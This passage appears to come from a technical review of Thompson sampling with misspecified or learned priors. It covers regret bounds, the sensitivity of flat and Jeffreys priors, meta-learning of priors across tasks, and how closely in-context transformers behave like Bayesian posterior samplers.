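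Thompson sampling does well on average under any prior, provided that the problems it faces are actually drawn from that prior. Under this assumption, Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that its Bayesian regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms is at most $14\sqrt{KT}$, or about 0.02 per round with two arms and a million rounds. They also show that for some priors every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$.

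### One true environment and two candidate models

Liu and Li study the smallest problem in which a wrong prior can matter. There are two arms and two models of their rewards, and the prior gives the true model a weight of $p$. They prove that the worst-case frequentist regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T/p}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is small}, \qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is near one}.$$

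At $T = 10{,}000$, leaving out constants, this is 1,000 for $p = 0.01$ and 10 for $p = 0.99$. Dividing the Bayesian regret by $p$, as in the previous section, would give 10,000 for $p = 0.01$, which is all the available reward. The upper bounds require that no reward is more than $s$ times as likely under one model as under the other, and they grow with $s$. The lower bounds hold without this condition.

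In the lower bound for a poor prior, the first arm succeeds half the time under both models. The second succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$ under the true model and $\tfrac12-\Delta$ under the false one. Only the second arm provides evidence, and the agent pulls it with probability equal to the true model's current weight. If that weight starts at $p = 0.01$, the agent initially pulls the second arm about once in 100 rounds, so it gathers evidence for the true model very slowly. In the lower bound for a good prior, the second arm is the worse one, with a true success rate of $\tfrac12-\Delta$. The agent pulls it only when it draws the false model, and it can rule that model out only through those pulls.

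Liu and Li choose $\Delta$ to make the problem as hard as possible, which gives $\Delta \approx 0.035$ in both numerical cases. The proven lower bounds are only 4.2 for $p = 0.01$ and 0.7 for $p = 0.99$. Because the expected weight of the true model never falls, the agent's regret in these two problems is at most 350 and 3.5, respectively. The figures of 1,000 and 10 therefore describe how regret grows and are not estimates of its size.

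### The martingale behind the bounds

Liu and Li's proof follows the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, $1/p_t(\theta^*)$. Suppose the agent pulls arm $i$ and receives reward $x$, which has probability $\ell_i(x \mid \theta)$ under model $\theta$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}(\theta^*)} = \frac{\sum_\theta p_t(\theta)\,\ell_i(x \mid \theta)}{p_t(\theta^*)\,\ell_i(x \mid \theta^*)}.$$

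To find the expected value under the true model, multiply by $\ell_i(x \mid \theta^*)$ and sum over all rewards. This factor cancels the one in the denominator, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_{t+1}(\theta^*)}\right] = \frac{1}{p_t(\theta^*)} \sum_\theta p_t(\theta) \sum_x \ell_i(x \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{p_t(\theta^*)}.$$

The last step holds because each model's reward probabilities sum to one, and so do the posterior weights. It also requires the true model to allow every reward that a false model allows. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale. For example, suppose the true model has a weight of 1/2 and predicts success with probability 0.6, while the false model predicts 0.4. A success raises the true model's weight to 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.4. The inverse of that weight starts at 2 and becomes 1.67 with probability 0.6 or 2.5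 with probability 0.4, so its average is still 2.

The inverse of the true model's weight is always positive and its average stays at $1/p$, so the probability that the weight ever falls to a level $B$ is at most $B/p$. For example, the weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value $p$, however long the agent runs.

To bound regret for a small $p$, Liu and Li follow the agent until the weight either rises to $3p/2$ or falls to $B$. Let $\Delta$ now be the true gap between the two arms. Until then, the agent gains evidence at a rate of at least order $B\Delta^2$ per round, so it loses at most order $1/(B\Delta)$. The weight falls to $B$ with probability at most $B/p$, after which the agent can lose at most $\Delta T$. Setting $B = \sqrt{p/T}/\Delta$ makes both expected losses at most of order $\sqrt{T/p}$. If the weight rises to $3p/2$, the argument repeats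 with a bound about 18% smaller. The bounds for all the stages sum to less than six times the first, and a similar argument covers weights above one third.

Liu and Li compare this with EXP4, an algorithm designed for bandits in which an adversary may choose the rewards. EXP4 can treat each model as an expert that recommends an arm, with the prior as the starting weights. Its regret is of order $KT\gamma + \ln(1/p)/\gamma$, where the designer chooses $\gamma$. Liu and Li set $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{h/T}$, where $h$ is the prior's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. EXP4's regret then depends on $p$ in the same way as Thompson sampling's, up to logarithmic factors. At $T = 10{,}000$, the formula gives about 2,000 for $p = 0.01$ and 52 for $p = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which does not depend on the prior, it gives 660 and 201. EXP4's sensitivity to the prior therefore depends largely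 on $\gamma$, and a designer who reduces that sensitivity also gives up some of the benefit of a good prior.

### A wrong prior compared with the right one

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two Thompson sampling agents that differ only in their priors, in environments drawn from a fixed distribution. One agent uses that distribution as its prior, and the other uses a prior at total variation distance $\varepsilon$ from it. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agents' expected total rewards over $H$ rounds differ by at most $2H^2\varepsilon$, for any two priors and any number of arms.

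The proof first compares the agents one step at a time, assuming they have the same history. Thompson sampling chooses each action using a single draw from the posterior, so the agents' action probabilities differ by at most the distance between their posteriors. The probability that their runs ever differ is at most the sum of these distances over all rounds, averaged over the histories that the agent with the right prior produces.

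The second step, the de-conditioning lemma, shows that the distance between the posteriors is at most $2\varepsilon$ on average in every round, though it can be much larger after particular histories. If the right prior gives some environment a probability of 1% and the wrong prior excludes it, an observation possible only in that environment can make the distance as large as possible, but such observations occur at most 1% of the time.

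For the general proof, consider three joint distributions of environments and histories:

- $P$ draws an environment from the right prior and then generates a history in it.
- $P'$ draws an environment from the wrong prior and generates a history in the same way.
- $M$ takes a history from $P$ and then draws an environment from the wrong agent's posterior for that history.

$P$ and $P'$ are $\varepsilon$ apart, because they differ only in the prior. $P'$ and $M$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, because they have the same posteriors and differ only in how likely each history is. So $P$ and $M$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Since each history is equally likely under $P$ and $M$, their distance is exactly the average distance between their posteriors.

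Over $H$ rounds, the runs therefore differ with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$. When they differ, their total rewards differ by at most $H$, so their expected total rewards differ by at most $2H^2\varepsilon$.

The difference can never exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only when $2H\varepsilon$ is below 1. This requires a distance below 0.05 for 10 rounds and below 0.00005 for 10,000 rounds. Suppose there is a single true environment and the prior gives it probability 0.99, so that $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Over 10,000 rounds, the theorem allows a loss of two million, while Liu and Li's formula for two models gives 10. The theorem is most useful for short tasks, such as recommending a few articles to a new visitor.

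### Why the horizon counts twice

The Bayes-optimal policy loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ on average, without the second factor of $H$. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound for Thompson sampling can need this factor. In their example, one of $N$ ordinary arms gives a reward of nearly 1 and the others give nearly 0. With probability $\varepsilon$, a special arm gives a reward of 1 and is the best arm. Otherwise its reward is tiny, and the exact amount reveals which ordinary arm is good.

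An agent with the right prior pulls the special arm with probability about $\varepsilon$ per round, because that arm might be the best. It then nearly always learns that the arm isn't the best, but also learns which ordinary arm is good, so it earns nearly 1 in every later round. The wrong prior gives the special arm no chance of being the best, so an agent with that prior never pulls it. With $H = 100$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent earns about 5.3 on average with the right prior and about 0.5 with the wrong one. The difference of 4.8 is close to $H^2\varepsilon/2 = 5$, and the theorem allows a difference of up to 20.

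A Bayes-optimal agent with the same wrong prior would pull the special arm first, because its reward is informative, and earn nearly 99. Thompson sampling never gives up reward for information, so here it finds the information only by chance, and that chance depends on a small probability in its prior.

The lower bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be far below $1/H$ and many more arms than rounds, so that random search almost never finds the good arm. With only 10 ordinary arms, the agent with the wrong prior finds the good arm within 10 rounds. It earns about 0.08 more than the agent with the right prior, which sometimes wastes a later round on the special arm. A wrong prior can therefore help Thompson sampling, and the theorem limits both the gain and the loss.

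Sensitivity also grows with the number of posterior samples. A variant of Thompson sampling draws $k$ environments per round and takes the arm with the highest mean reward in any of them. Its upper bound is $2kH^2\varepsilon$, and its lower bound also grows in proportion to $k$, because each draw is another chance to act on something the two priors disagree about. For a two-step look-ahead method with 20 arms and 10 samples at each stage, the upper bound is 4,600 times that of ordinary Thompson sampling. That larger bound alone is a poor reason to avoid looking ahead. Simchowitz and colleagues tested the method on a problem where some arms gave little reward but revealed which arm was best. With the right prior, it collected much more reward than Thompson sampling, which never pulled those arms.

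### Why flat priors work in ordinary bandits

Thompson sampling with uniform priors does well in ordinary bandits, even when the prior gives the truth a tiny probability. With 10 arms and 101 possible success rates for each, a uniform prior gives the true combination a probability of about $10^{-20}$, so $\sqrt{T/p}$ is a trillion at $T = 10{,}000$. But many environments close to the truth have the same best arm, so the agent can choose well without identifying the true one. Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved regret bounds in 2012 and 2013 that hold in every fixed $K$-armed environment and are comparable to those for UCB, the standard frequentist algorithm. Liu and Li's lower bounds do not contradict this, because they allow arbitrary sets of models.

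A flat prior also lets the agent recover from a bad start. Suppose the best arm succeeds 70% of the time and the agent knows that the other succeeds 50% of the time. The best arm fails on its first $n$ pulls with probability $0.3^n$. Its posterior is then Beta$(1,n+1)$, under which the probability that its success rate exceeds 0.5 is $2^{-(n+1)}$, so the agent waits $2^{n+1}$ rounds on average before trying it again. Five failures, for example, have a probability of 0.24% and lead to an average wait of 64 rounds. Each further failure doubles the average wait but multiplies the probability by 0.3, so the total expected delay from such starts is finite.

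With the sceptical Beta(1,20) prior, the total is still finite, but every wait is about 500,000 times as long. The agent waits about a million rounds before it first tries the arm. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the standard frequentist bounds rely on diffuse priors to make the agent explore every arm enough.

### Uninformative priors that fail

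Some priors that look uninformative lack this property. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, study normally distributed rewards with unknown means and variances, using priors that are flat in the mean and proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-1-\alpha}$ in the variance $\sigma^2$. The prior is uniform in the variance at $\alpha = -1$, the reference prior at $\alpha = 0$, and the Jeffreys prior at $\alpha = 1/2$. Statisticians derive the last two from formal rules for expressing ignorance.

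The agent can neglect the best arm for a long time if that arm's first rewards are both low and close together. It then infers that there is little noise and that it knows the arm's mean precisely. Suppose the best arm has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the agent knows that the other arm has mean 0. If the first two rewards from the best arm are −0.99 and −1.01, an agent with the Jeffreys prior believes there is only a one in 40,000 chance that the arm's mean is above 0. It therefore waits 40,000 rounds on average before trying the arm again.

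As in the earlier example, the result depends on whether bad starts become rare faster than the waits grow. For each prior, the table uses the number of initial pulls that Honda and Takemura's algorithm makes, and shows what happens when the first rewards are ten times closer together.

| Prior | Initial pulls per arm | Change in probability | Change in waiting time | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
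| Uniform in the variance | 5 | 1/10,000 | 100 times as long | Grows at the best possible rate |
| Reference | 3 | 1/100 | 100 times as long | Misses the best possible rate in some problems |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 1/10 | 100 times as long | Grows as a power of $T$ |

With the Jeffreys prior, each tenfold reduction in the spread therefore adds ten times as much to the expected wait as the previous reduction did, until the wait reaches the horizon. By this calculation, expected regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. Five initial pulls would slow the growth but not stop it, because each tenfold reduction would then divide the probability by 10,000 but multiply the wait by 100,000.

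Honda and Takemura note that these priors still perform well in most runs, because their high average loss comes from rare but enormous losses. For rewards that are either successes or failures, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both reach the best possible rate.

### What each guarantee compares

The four kinds of guarantee differ in what they compare the agent with and in which environments they cover.

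| Result | Compares the agent with | Environments covered | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Liu | Always pulling the best arm | Average over the agent's own prior | At most $14\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Liu and Li | Always pulling the best arm | One fixed environment with prior weight $p$, two arms and two models | Order $\sqrt{T/p}$ or $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Thompson sampling with the right prior | Average over the true distribution | At most $2H^2\varepsilon$ |
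| Agrawal and Goyal | Always pulling the best arm | Every fixed $K$-armed environment, with a flat prior | Comparable to UCB |

For example, the distance between a flat prior and the true distribution of environments may be nearly 1. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is then too loose to be useful, but the frequentist guarantee still applies. Over ten rounds, the frequentist guarantee is of little use, while a prior within 0.01 of the true distribution reduces the agent's reward by at most 2 units.

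### Recent results on informative priors

If a designer is unsure how large the rewards might be, a wide prior may add little regret. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, consider rewards that depend linearly on unknown coefficients. Earlier bounds on regret over $T$ rounds multiplied the width of the prior by $\sqrt{T}$, but they prove a bound in which the width only adds a term without the $\sqrt{T}$ factor. With five coefficients, a prior standard deviation of 10 for each, actions of length at most 1, noise of variance 1 and 10,000 rounds, the older bound is about 11,200 and the new one about 610, leaving out constants and logarithms. However, both bounds are for Bayesian regret, so they assume that the coefficients are drawn from the wide prior.

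Confidence in the wrong arm is more expensive. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, suppose that a prior gives one of $K$ arms probability $q$ of being the best, when another arm actually is. Let $L = \ln\big(q(K-1)/(1-q)\big)$, the log-odds in favour of the wrong arm. For some bandit with a gap of $\Delta$ between the arms, they show that the agent must lose at least

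$$\frac{(1-\delta)L + 2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} - 1}{4\ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}}$$

before it identifies the best arm with confidence $1-\delta$. This holds for Thompson sampling and any other algorithm that never favours an arm it considers less likely to be the best.

Shufaro and colleagues use the example of dosing a chemotherapy drug, with eight dose levels and a reward gap of 0.2. If the prior gives a wrong dose an 80% probability of being best, the regret from reaching 99% confidence is at least 6.0, or about 30 treatment cycles at an inferior dose. The bound would be 4.0 for a prior with no preference and 9.4 for one that gives the wrong dose a probability of 99.9%. This minimum grows only with the logarithm of the prior's confidence, but Thompson sampling can lose more when its only evidence comes from an arm that the prior rates as unlikely to be best, as in Liu and Li's example.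 The simulations by Shufaro and colleagues score only 11 cycles per patient, so even the minimum can require more cycles than a patient has.

An informative prior still helped in those simulations. Shufaro and colleagues used a simplified model of the drug and one blood sample to recommend a dose, and built the prior from how often such recommendations are right. Over 10,000 simulated patients, Thompson sampling had an average regret of 1.66 with this prior and 3.07 without it. When they deliberately miscalibrated the drug model, regret with the prior rose only to 1.83. Following the model's recommendation without learning from later results gave regrets of up to 3.60, which is worse than the 2.97 from standard dosing.

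Whether an inaccurate prior is useful can also depend on the number of good arms. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) tests a nearly greedy method that starts from a noisy ranking of the arms. Over 50,000 rounds with 20 arms, its regret averages 588, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling. With 2,000 arms, its regret averages 174, compared with 1,166 for Thompson sampling. When there are many arms, even a noisy ranking puts some good ones near the top, and a few pulls correct the errors about individual arms. In Simchowitz and colleagues' example, by contrast, more arms make the wrong prior more harmful because only one ordinary arm is good.

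Some designers now take priors from language models. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) converts text signals from new comments into beta priors, because those comments have no clicks yet. *Structure, Not Belief* tests a similar method, which adds imaginary successes for the recommended arms, and finds no benefit because the real data soon outweigh them. Mixing recommendations directly into the choice of arms reduces regret by 5.8% when a simulated adviser groups the arms correctly, but raises it by 10.5% when the groups are random.

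The same experiments show why a gain that seems to come from an informative prior should be checked against a control. Using the adviser's groups to correlate the posterior draws reduced regret by 13.9%, but random groups reduced it by 13.8%. Shrinking the random variation in the draws to 60% of its usual size, without using any advice, reduced regret by 27.1% over 2,500 rounds. The correlations helped mainly by making the agent explore less, and most of the gain disappeared over 25,000 rounds.

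Small changes to a reasonable prior often make little difference. In the experiments of *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026), regret stayed nearly the same across several Gaussian prior means and across prior standard deviations from 0.1 to 1. But this may not hold for a prior that makes the best action look very unlikely. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* replaces the explicit prior with a pretrained model that generates the missing outcomes, and its regret bound includes a loss per round that does not shrink as $T$ grows. Such a loss cannot be avoided in general for bandits without context.

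## Can an agent learn a good prior from earlier tasks?

A website that keeps testing new designs, or a news service with thousands of new readers, faces many short, similar learning problems. We can model these problems, or tasks, as independent draws from the same unknown distribution. The agent could use this distribution as its prior if it knew it, but otherwise it can estimate the distribution from earlier tasks and use the estimate. Researchers call this meta-learning.

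A prior estimated from earlier tasks will be somewhat wrong, and if it makes an arm look bad, the agent may avoid that arm in every new task. Methods with guarantees therefore usually force the agent to explore.

### A prior over priors

In *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021) give the agent a meta-prior, a probability distribution over possible priors. At the start of each task, the agent draws one prior from the meta-prior and uses it for Thompson sampling throughout the task. After the task, it updates the meta-prior by Bayes' rule. One test problem has two arms and two candidate priors. Under the first prior, the arms' success rates come from Beta(6,2) and Beta(2,6) respectively, and the second swaps these distributions. An agent that knows which prior is right can identify the better arm with 98.5% confidence before its first pull.

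In their Gaussian version, an arm's mean reward varies between tasks with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ around an unknown centre, and single rewards have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the agent pulls the arm $n$ times in a task, the precision (one over the variance) of its estimate of the centre rises by

$$\frac{n}{n\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, one pull in a task adds 0.99 to the precision of the agent's estimate of the prior mean, and 200 pulls add 67. No number of pulls in one task can add more than 100, because the task contains only one draw from the prior, so the agent needs more tasks to learn more.

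For $M$ tasks of $H$ rounds with $K$ arms, Kveton and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

$$M\sqrt{K}\left(\sqrt{H + \tfrac{K\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{K\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}}\right) + KH^2\sqrt{M}.$$

The first term is the bound for Thompson sampling with the true prior, and the second is the extra regret from having to learn that prior. Per task, this extra regret falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$. The proof requires the agent to pull every arm once at the end of each task. Without this rule, the proof would need a result on how often Thompson sampling with a wrong prior pulls each arm, and Kveton and colleagues knew of none.

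The bound is very pessimistic. With two arms, 200 rounds and a meta-prior of width 0.5, it guarantees an advantage over ignoring earlier tasks only after nearly 100 million tasks, leaving out constants and logarithms. In simulations with the same settings, Kveton and colleagues found that after just a few tasks, regret per task was close to that of an agent with the true prior. The advantage shrank when tasks differed more from one another, because the prior's centre is then less informative about any one task. Making the meta-prior three times too wide or too narrow did no serious harm, but it was still centred correctly in this test.

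### Explore, estimate, then plug in

Simchowitz and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no meta-prior. The agent explores for a number of tasks, estimates the prior from the results, and uses that estimate in all later tasks.

The agent needs at least two pulls per exploration task. Under both Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100), the first pull succeeds half the time, so single pulls cannot tell these priors apart. But two pulls of the same arm both succeed in 33.3% of tasks under Beta(1,1) and in only 25.1% under Beta(100,100), because success rates vary more between tasks under Beta(1,1). Let $p$ be the overall share of successes and $q$ the share of tasks in which both pulls succeed. Then

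$$\alpha + \beta = \frac{p-q}{q-p^2}, \qquad \alpha = p(\alpha+\beta).$$

The agent can estimate the prior by replacing $p$ and $q$ with the observed shares. This is the method of moments, which sets a model's parameters so that its averages match those in the data. It works poorly if tasks are nearly identical. Under Beta(100,100), $q-p^2$ is only 0.0012, but the sampling error of its estimate after 1,000 tasks is about 0.008. The agent could easily mistake this prior for Beta(13,13), or get a negative estimate of $q-p^2$, which no beta distribution can match.

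Simchowitz and colleagues prove how many exploration tasks are enough to estimate the true prior to within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, with high probability. The table leaves out logarithms and a constant that depends on the true prior.

| Prior | Exploration tasks needed | Effect of doubling the number of arms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent beta | $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times as many |
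| Gaussian, covariance known | $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times as many |
| Gaussian, covariance unknown | $K^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 16 times as many |

The covariance describes how much each arm's mean varies between tasks and how the arms' means vary together. Learning it takes many tasks because the agent needs data on pairs of arms. If it picks two arms at random in each task, a given pair out of six arms comes up only once in 18 tasks on average. A longer horizon $H$ also requires more exploration tasks. The loss from a wrong prior can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, so to keep the guaranteed loss per task constant, $\varepsilon$ must shrink as $1/H^2$, which makes the number of exploration tasks grow as $H^4$.

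### What learning the covariance added

Simchowitz and colleagues tested the recipe on a Gaussian bandit with six arms and ten rounds per task. The arms formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and none between groups. The first arm had a mean of 0.5, the fourth 0.1 and the others 0. They compared four versions of Thompson sampling over 10,000 tasks, with 100 repetitions:

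- an oracle with the true prior
- an agent with a wrong prior, in which every mean was 0 and all arms were independent
- an agent that learned the means but still assumed independence
- an agent that learned both the means and the covariance.

Both learning agents soon overtook the one with the wrong prior. After 5,000 exploration tasks, the agent that had learned the covariance did about as well as the oracle, while the one that had learned only the means levelled off at a much lower reward. Correlations help here because ten rounds are too few to test six arms separately. Suppose the agent pulls the first arm and gets −1.5. With the true covariance, its estimates for the second and third arms drop from 0 to −0.9, so it switches to the other group. An agent that assumes independence still estimates 0 for both arms.

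These results leave out the reward lost during exploration. Choosing arms at random earns an average of 1 per task, while always pulling the first arm would earn 5, so 5,000 exploration tasks lose about 20,000 units of reward. The learning curves also overstate how well the learning agents perform, because Simchowitz and colleagues chose the best exploration length for each point in hindsight.

### When only the final recommendation counts

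Azizi, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization*, study tasks in which the agent experiments for $H$ rounds and then recommends one arm. The agent recommends each arm with probability equal to its share of the pulls, so its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by $H$. For rewards between 0 and 1, a prior at distance $\varepsilon$ from the truth then raises expected simple regret by at most $2H\varepsilon$ per task. They also construct cases in which the increase for Thompson sampling is nearly $H\varepsilon/2$.

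"Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization" compares a Bayesian agent that has a meta-prior with a frequentist agent that estimates the prior directly. Over $M$ tasks of $H$ rounds each, total simple regret is at most of order $M/\sqrt{H}$ for the Bayesian agent and $M/\sqrt{H} + H\sqrt{M}$ for the frequentist one, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. The extra term in the frequentist bound is the larger of the two until $M$ exceeds $H^3$, which is a million tasks when each has 100 rounds. But the Bayesian guarantee assumes that the meta-prior is correct, and exact updates are practical only for a few families of distributions.

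In simulations with 200 tasks of 100 rounds, both agents came close to an oracle in ordinary Gaussian bandits. Azizi and colleagues then shifted the centre of the Bayesian agent's meta-prior by random amounts of up to 50, although the meta-prior's true standard deviation was 1. After the shift, the frequentist agent did better than the Bayesian one. This test is harsher than the one in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, and it shows that an agent that learns its prior can still be harmed by a wrong meta-prior. In linear bandits, where many arms share a few parameters, the same shift harmed the Bayesian agent less.

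### Learning a prior for Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the agent could learn a prior over transition probabilities and rewards. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) instead learns a prior over action values. It assumes that the best achievable return after each action is a weighted sum of known features, and that each task's weights come from a shared Gaussian distribution.

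The first algorithm, MTSRL, is given the covariance of this distribution but not its mean. It handles the first tasks with a generic version of Thompson sampling that samples action values. After that, it estimates the weights of each past task by least squares and uses their average over tasks as its prior mean. A second algorithm, MTSRL+, also estimates the covariance and then widens it, because an agent that underestimated how much tasks differ would have too confident a prior and explore too little.

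Zhou and colleagues measure the reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true prior. For $M$ tasks, each with $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the loss is at most of order

$$H^4S^{3/2}\sqrt{ANM} \quad\text{for MTSRL}, \qquad H^4S^{3/2}\sqrt{AN^3M} \quad\text{for MTSRL+},$$

apart from logarithms, once there are enough tasks. The bound for the generic method grows in proportion to $M$. Learning the mean improves on it after about $H^2$ tasks, and learning the covariance as well after about $H^2N^2$.

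Zhou and colleagues simulated a service that recommends five out of ten products to each customer, one at a time, over 200 episodes per customer. Whether a customer likes a product depends on their reactions to the previous ones. With these numbers, $H^2$ is 25 and $H^2N^2$ is a million. Yet MTSRL+ had almost no further loss after a brief exploration phase, and at 200 customers the generic method had 32% more regret than MTSRL+. MTSRL+ did well even though the true action values need not be weighted sums of the features and the true prior over the weights need not be Gaussian. It even slightly outperformed the oracle, which is not a true upper limit here because they had to approximate its prior. A version that treated each decision as a separate bandit did well at first, but the generic method eventually overtook it by learning how one recommendation affects the next.

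### Networks whose training tasks act as a prior

A designer can also leave the prior implicit by training a neural network with memory on many tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives the theoretical reason this can work. Training optimises the network's average performance over tasks sampled from a distribution, so a fully optimised network should behave like a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is that distribution.

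Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the optimal solution. They trained recurrent networks on episodes of 20 steps, with new task parameters in each episode. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the networks could adapt only through their memory. The networks' predictions were almost identical to the optimal ones, and they earned nearly the optimal reward in the bandits. Much of what they stored in memory corresponded to the counts and averages that a Bayesian agent would keep. Mikulik and colleagues note that in harder problems, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy or training may not find it.

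Similar rewards do not prove that a network uses one consistent prior. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines transformers that learn in context, adapting to a new task from a record of past actions and rewards without changing their weights. In one standard method, the transformer learns to predict the best arm from such a record. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, it would choose arms just as Thompson sampling does.

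Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that any agent sampling from a posterior must meet. First, its choices may depend on the record only through the statistics that matter, so a success followed by a failure must have the same effect as a failure followed by a success. Second, if it generates imaginary future rewards and adds them to the record, its probability of choosing each arm must stay the same on average. The transformers violated both conditions in Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits, even when they performed much like Thompson sampling. Forcing them to ignore the order of the record did not remove the violations. A guarantee for Thompson sampling with a slightly wrong prior may therefore not cover a network that merely earns similar rewards.

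### Too few training tasks, or the wrong ones

The number of training tasks can change what kind of prior a network acquires. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that, in linear regression, a transformer trained on too few tasks behaves as if one of them must be the true one. If the training tasks have slopes of −1, 0 and 1 and the true slope is 0.6, such a transformer will settle on a slope of 1, and further examples will not correct it. Above a critical level of task diversity, the transformer instead approaches ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian prior over all possible coefficients. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of transition when the training tasks have more structure, and the transition does not depend on which tasks the test uses.

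Any finite list of training tasks excludes nearly every new task, and an exact Bayesian agent with that list as its prior would exclude them too. The networks that generalise are therefore not exact Bayesian agents for the tasks they saw. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that an ideal Bayesian predictor will converge on the true task, but assumes a grain of truth. Real networks can sometimes do without this assumption. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, when all tasks share a low-dimensional structure, sufficiently diverse training can let a network handle tasks to which the training distribution gives zero density.

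The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents linear tasks as points on a sphere and trains transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole. If that angle is less than about 120 degrees, the transformers learn a specialised solution that fails on tasks near the opposite pole. With a larger angle, they learn a general solution that works over the whole sphere. The threshold hardly changes with the number of dimensions, but nonlinear tasks may have no such threshold.

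The evidence from larger systems is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the prior. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin et al., 2026) trained a transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 control tasks from ten domains, including robotics, driving and building heating. On training tasks in four of the domains, the model nearly matched the expert demonstrators from its first episode, with no record to learn from. On 46 held-out tasks, it reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrators' performance in four domains, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. But it first received expert demonstrations of each held-out task, so these scores measure how well it uses good data, whereas the main danger of a wrong prior is that the agent fails to collect such data.

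In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), a transformer can infer the prior from earlier tasks, much as Meta-Thompson sampling does. Its input contains data from 20 earlier tasks together with data from the new one. But its training still covers only a limited range of priors, and the paper tests priors outside that range separately.

### What earlier tasks cannot teach

The guarantees for learned priors assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. If they don't, a well-learned prior can be worse than a vague one. Suppose an agent in Kveton and colleagues' Gaussian setting has learned that the means of two arms vary between tasks around 0.5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the next task, the second arm has a mean of 1. Thompson sampling initially picks this arm with a probability of about one in 5,000, so it has at most about a 4% chance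 of ever picking it in 200 rounds. If it never does, it loses about 100 units of reward. An agent that had ignored the earlier tasks would have started with no preference between the arms.

If the change is permanent, a forced pull in each task will gradually reveal it. But the agent assumes that the prior is fixed, so it gives old tasks as much weight as new ones. If each task adds one pull, then after 100 tasks in which the second arm's mean was near 0, the agent needs about 100 more with a mean near 1 before its estimate reaches 0.5.

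Rare environments are a problem even when the distribution never changes. An environment that makes up 0.1% of tasks has a 74% chance of not appearing among the first 300. Simchowitz and colleagues ran an experiment with 16 possible environments, 12 of which each had a probability of only 1/120. Their agent explored for up to 200 tasks, then set each environment's prior probability to the share of those tasks in which it had identified that environment. After 100 exploration tasks, at least five of the rare environments would still be missing on average, and the agent's prior would give them zero probability. This has little effect on average reward, because those five make up only about 4% of tasks. A designer who worries about such cases may prefer a prior chosen for its worst-case performance to one that fits past tasks.

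Assuming a smooth family of priors, such as beta distributions, avoids zero probabilities, but the probabilities can still be far too low. Suppose an arm succeeds 10% of the time in 99% of tasks and 90% of the time in the rest. Even with unlimited data, the method of moments gives roughly Beta(1.5, 12.7), which has the correct mean and variance. But this prior assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to success rates above 85%, which occur in 1% of tasks. If the alternative is a safe arm with a reward of 0.5, Thompson sampling with the fitted prior has about a 5% chance of trying the uncertain arm within 100 rounds, compared with 63% if it used the true distribution as its prior.

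## What happens when the prior rules out the true environment?

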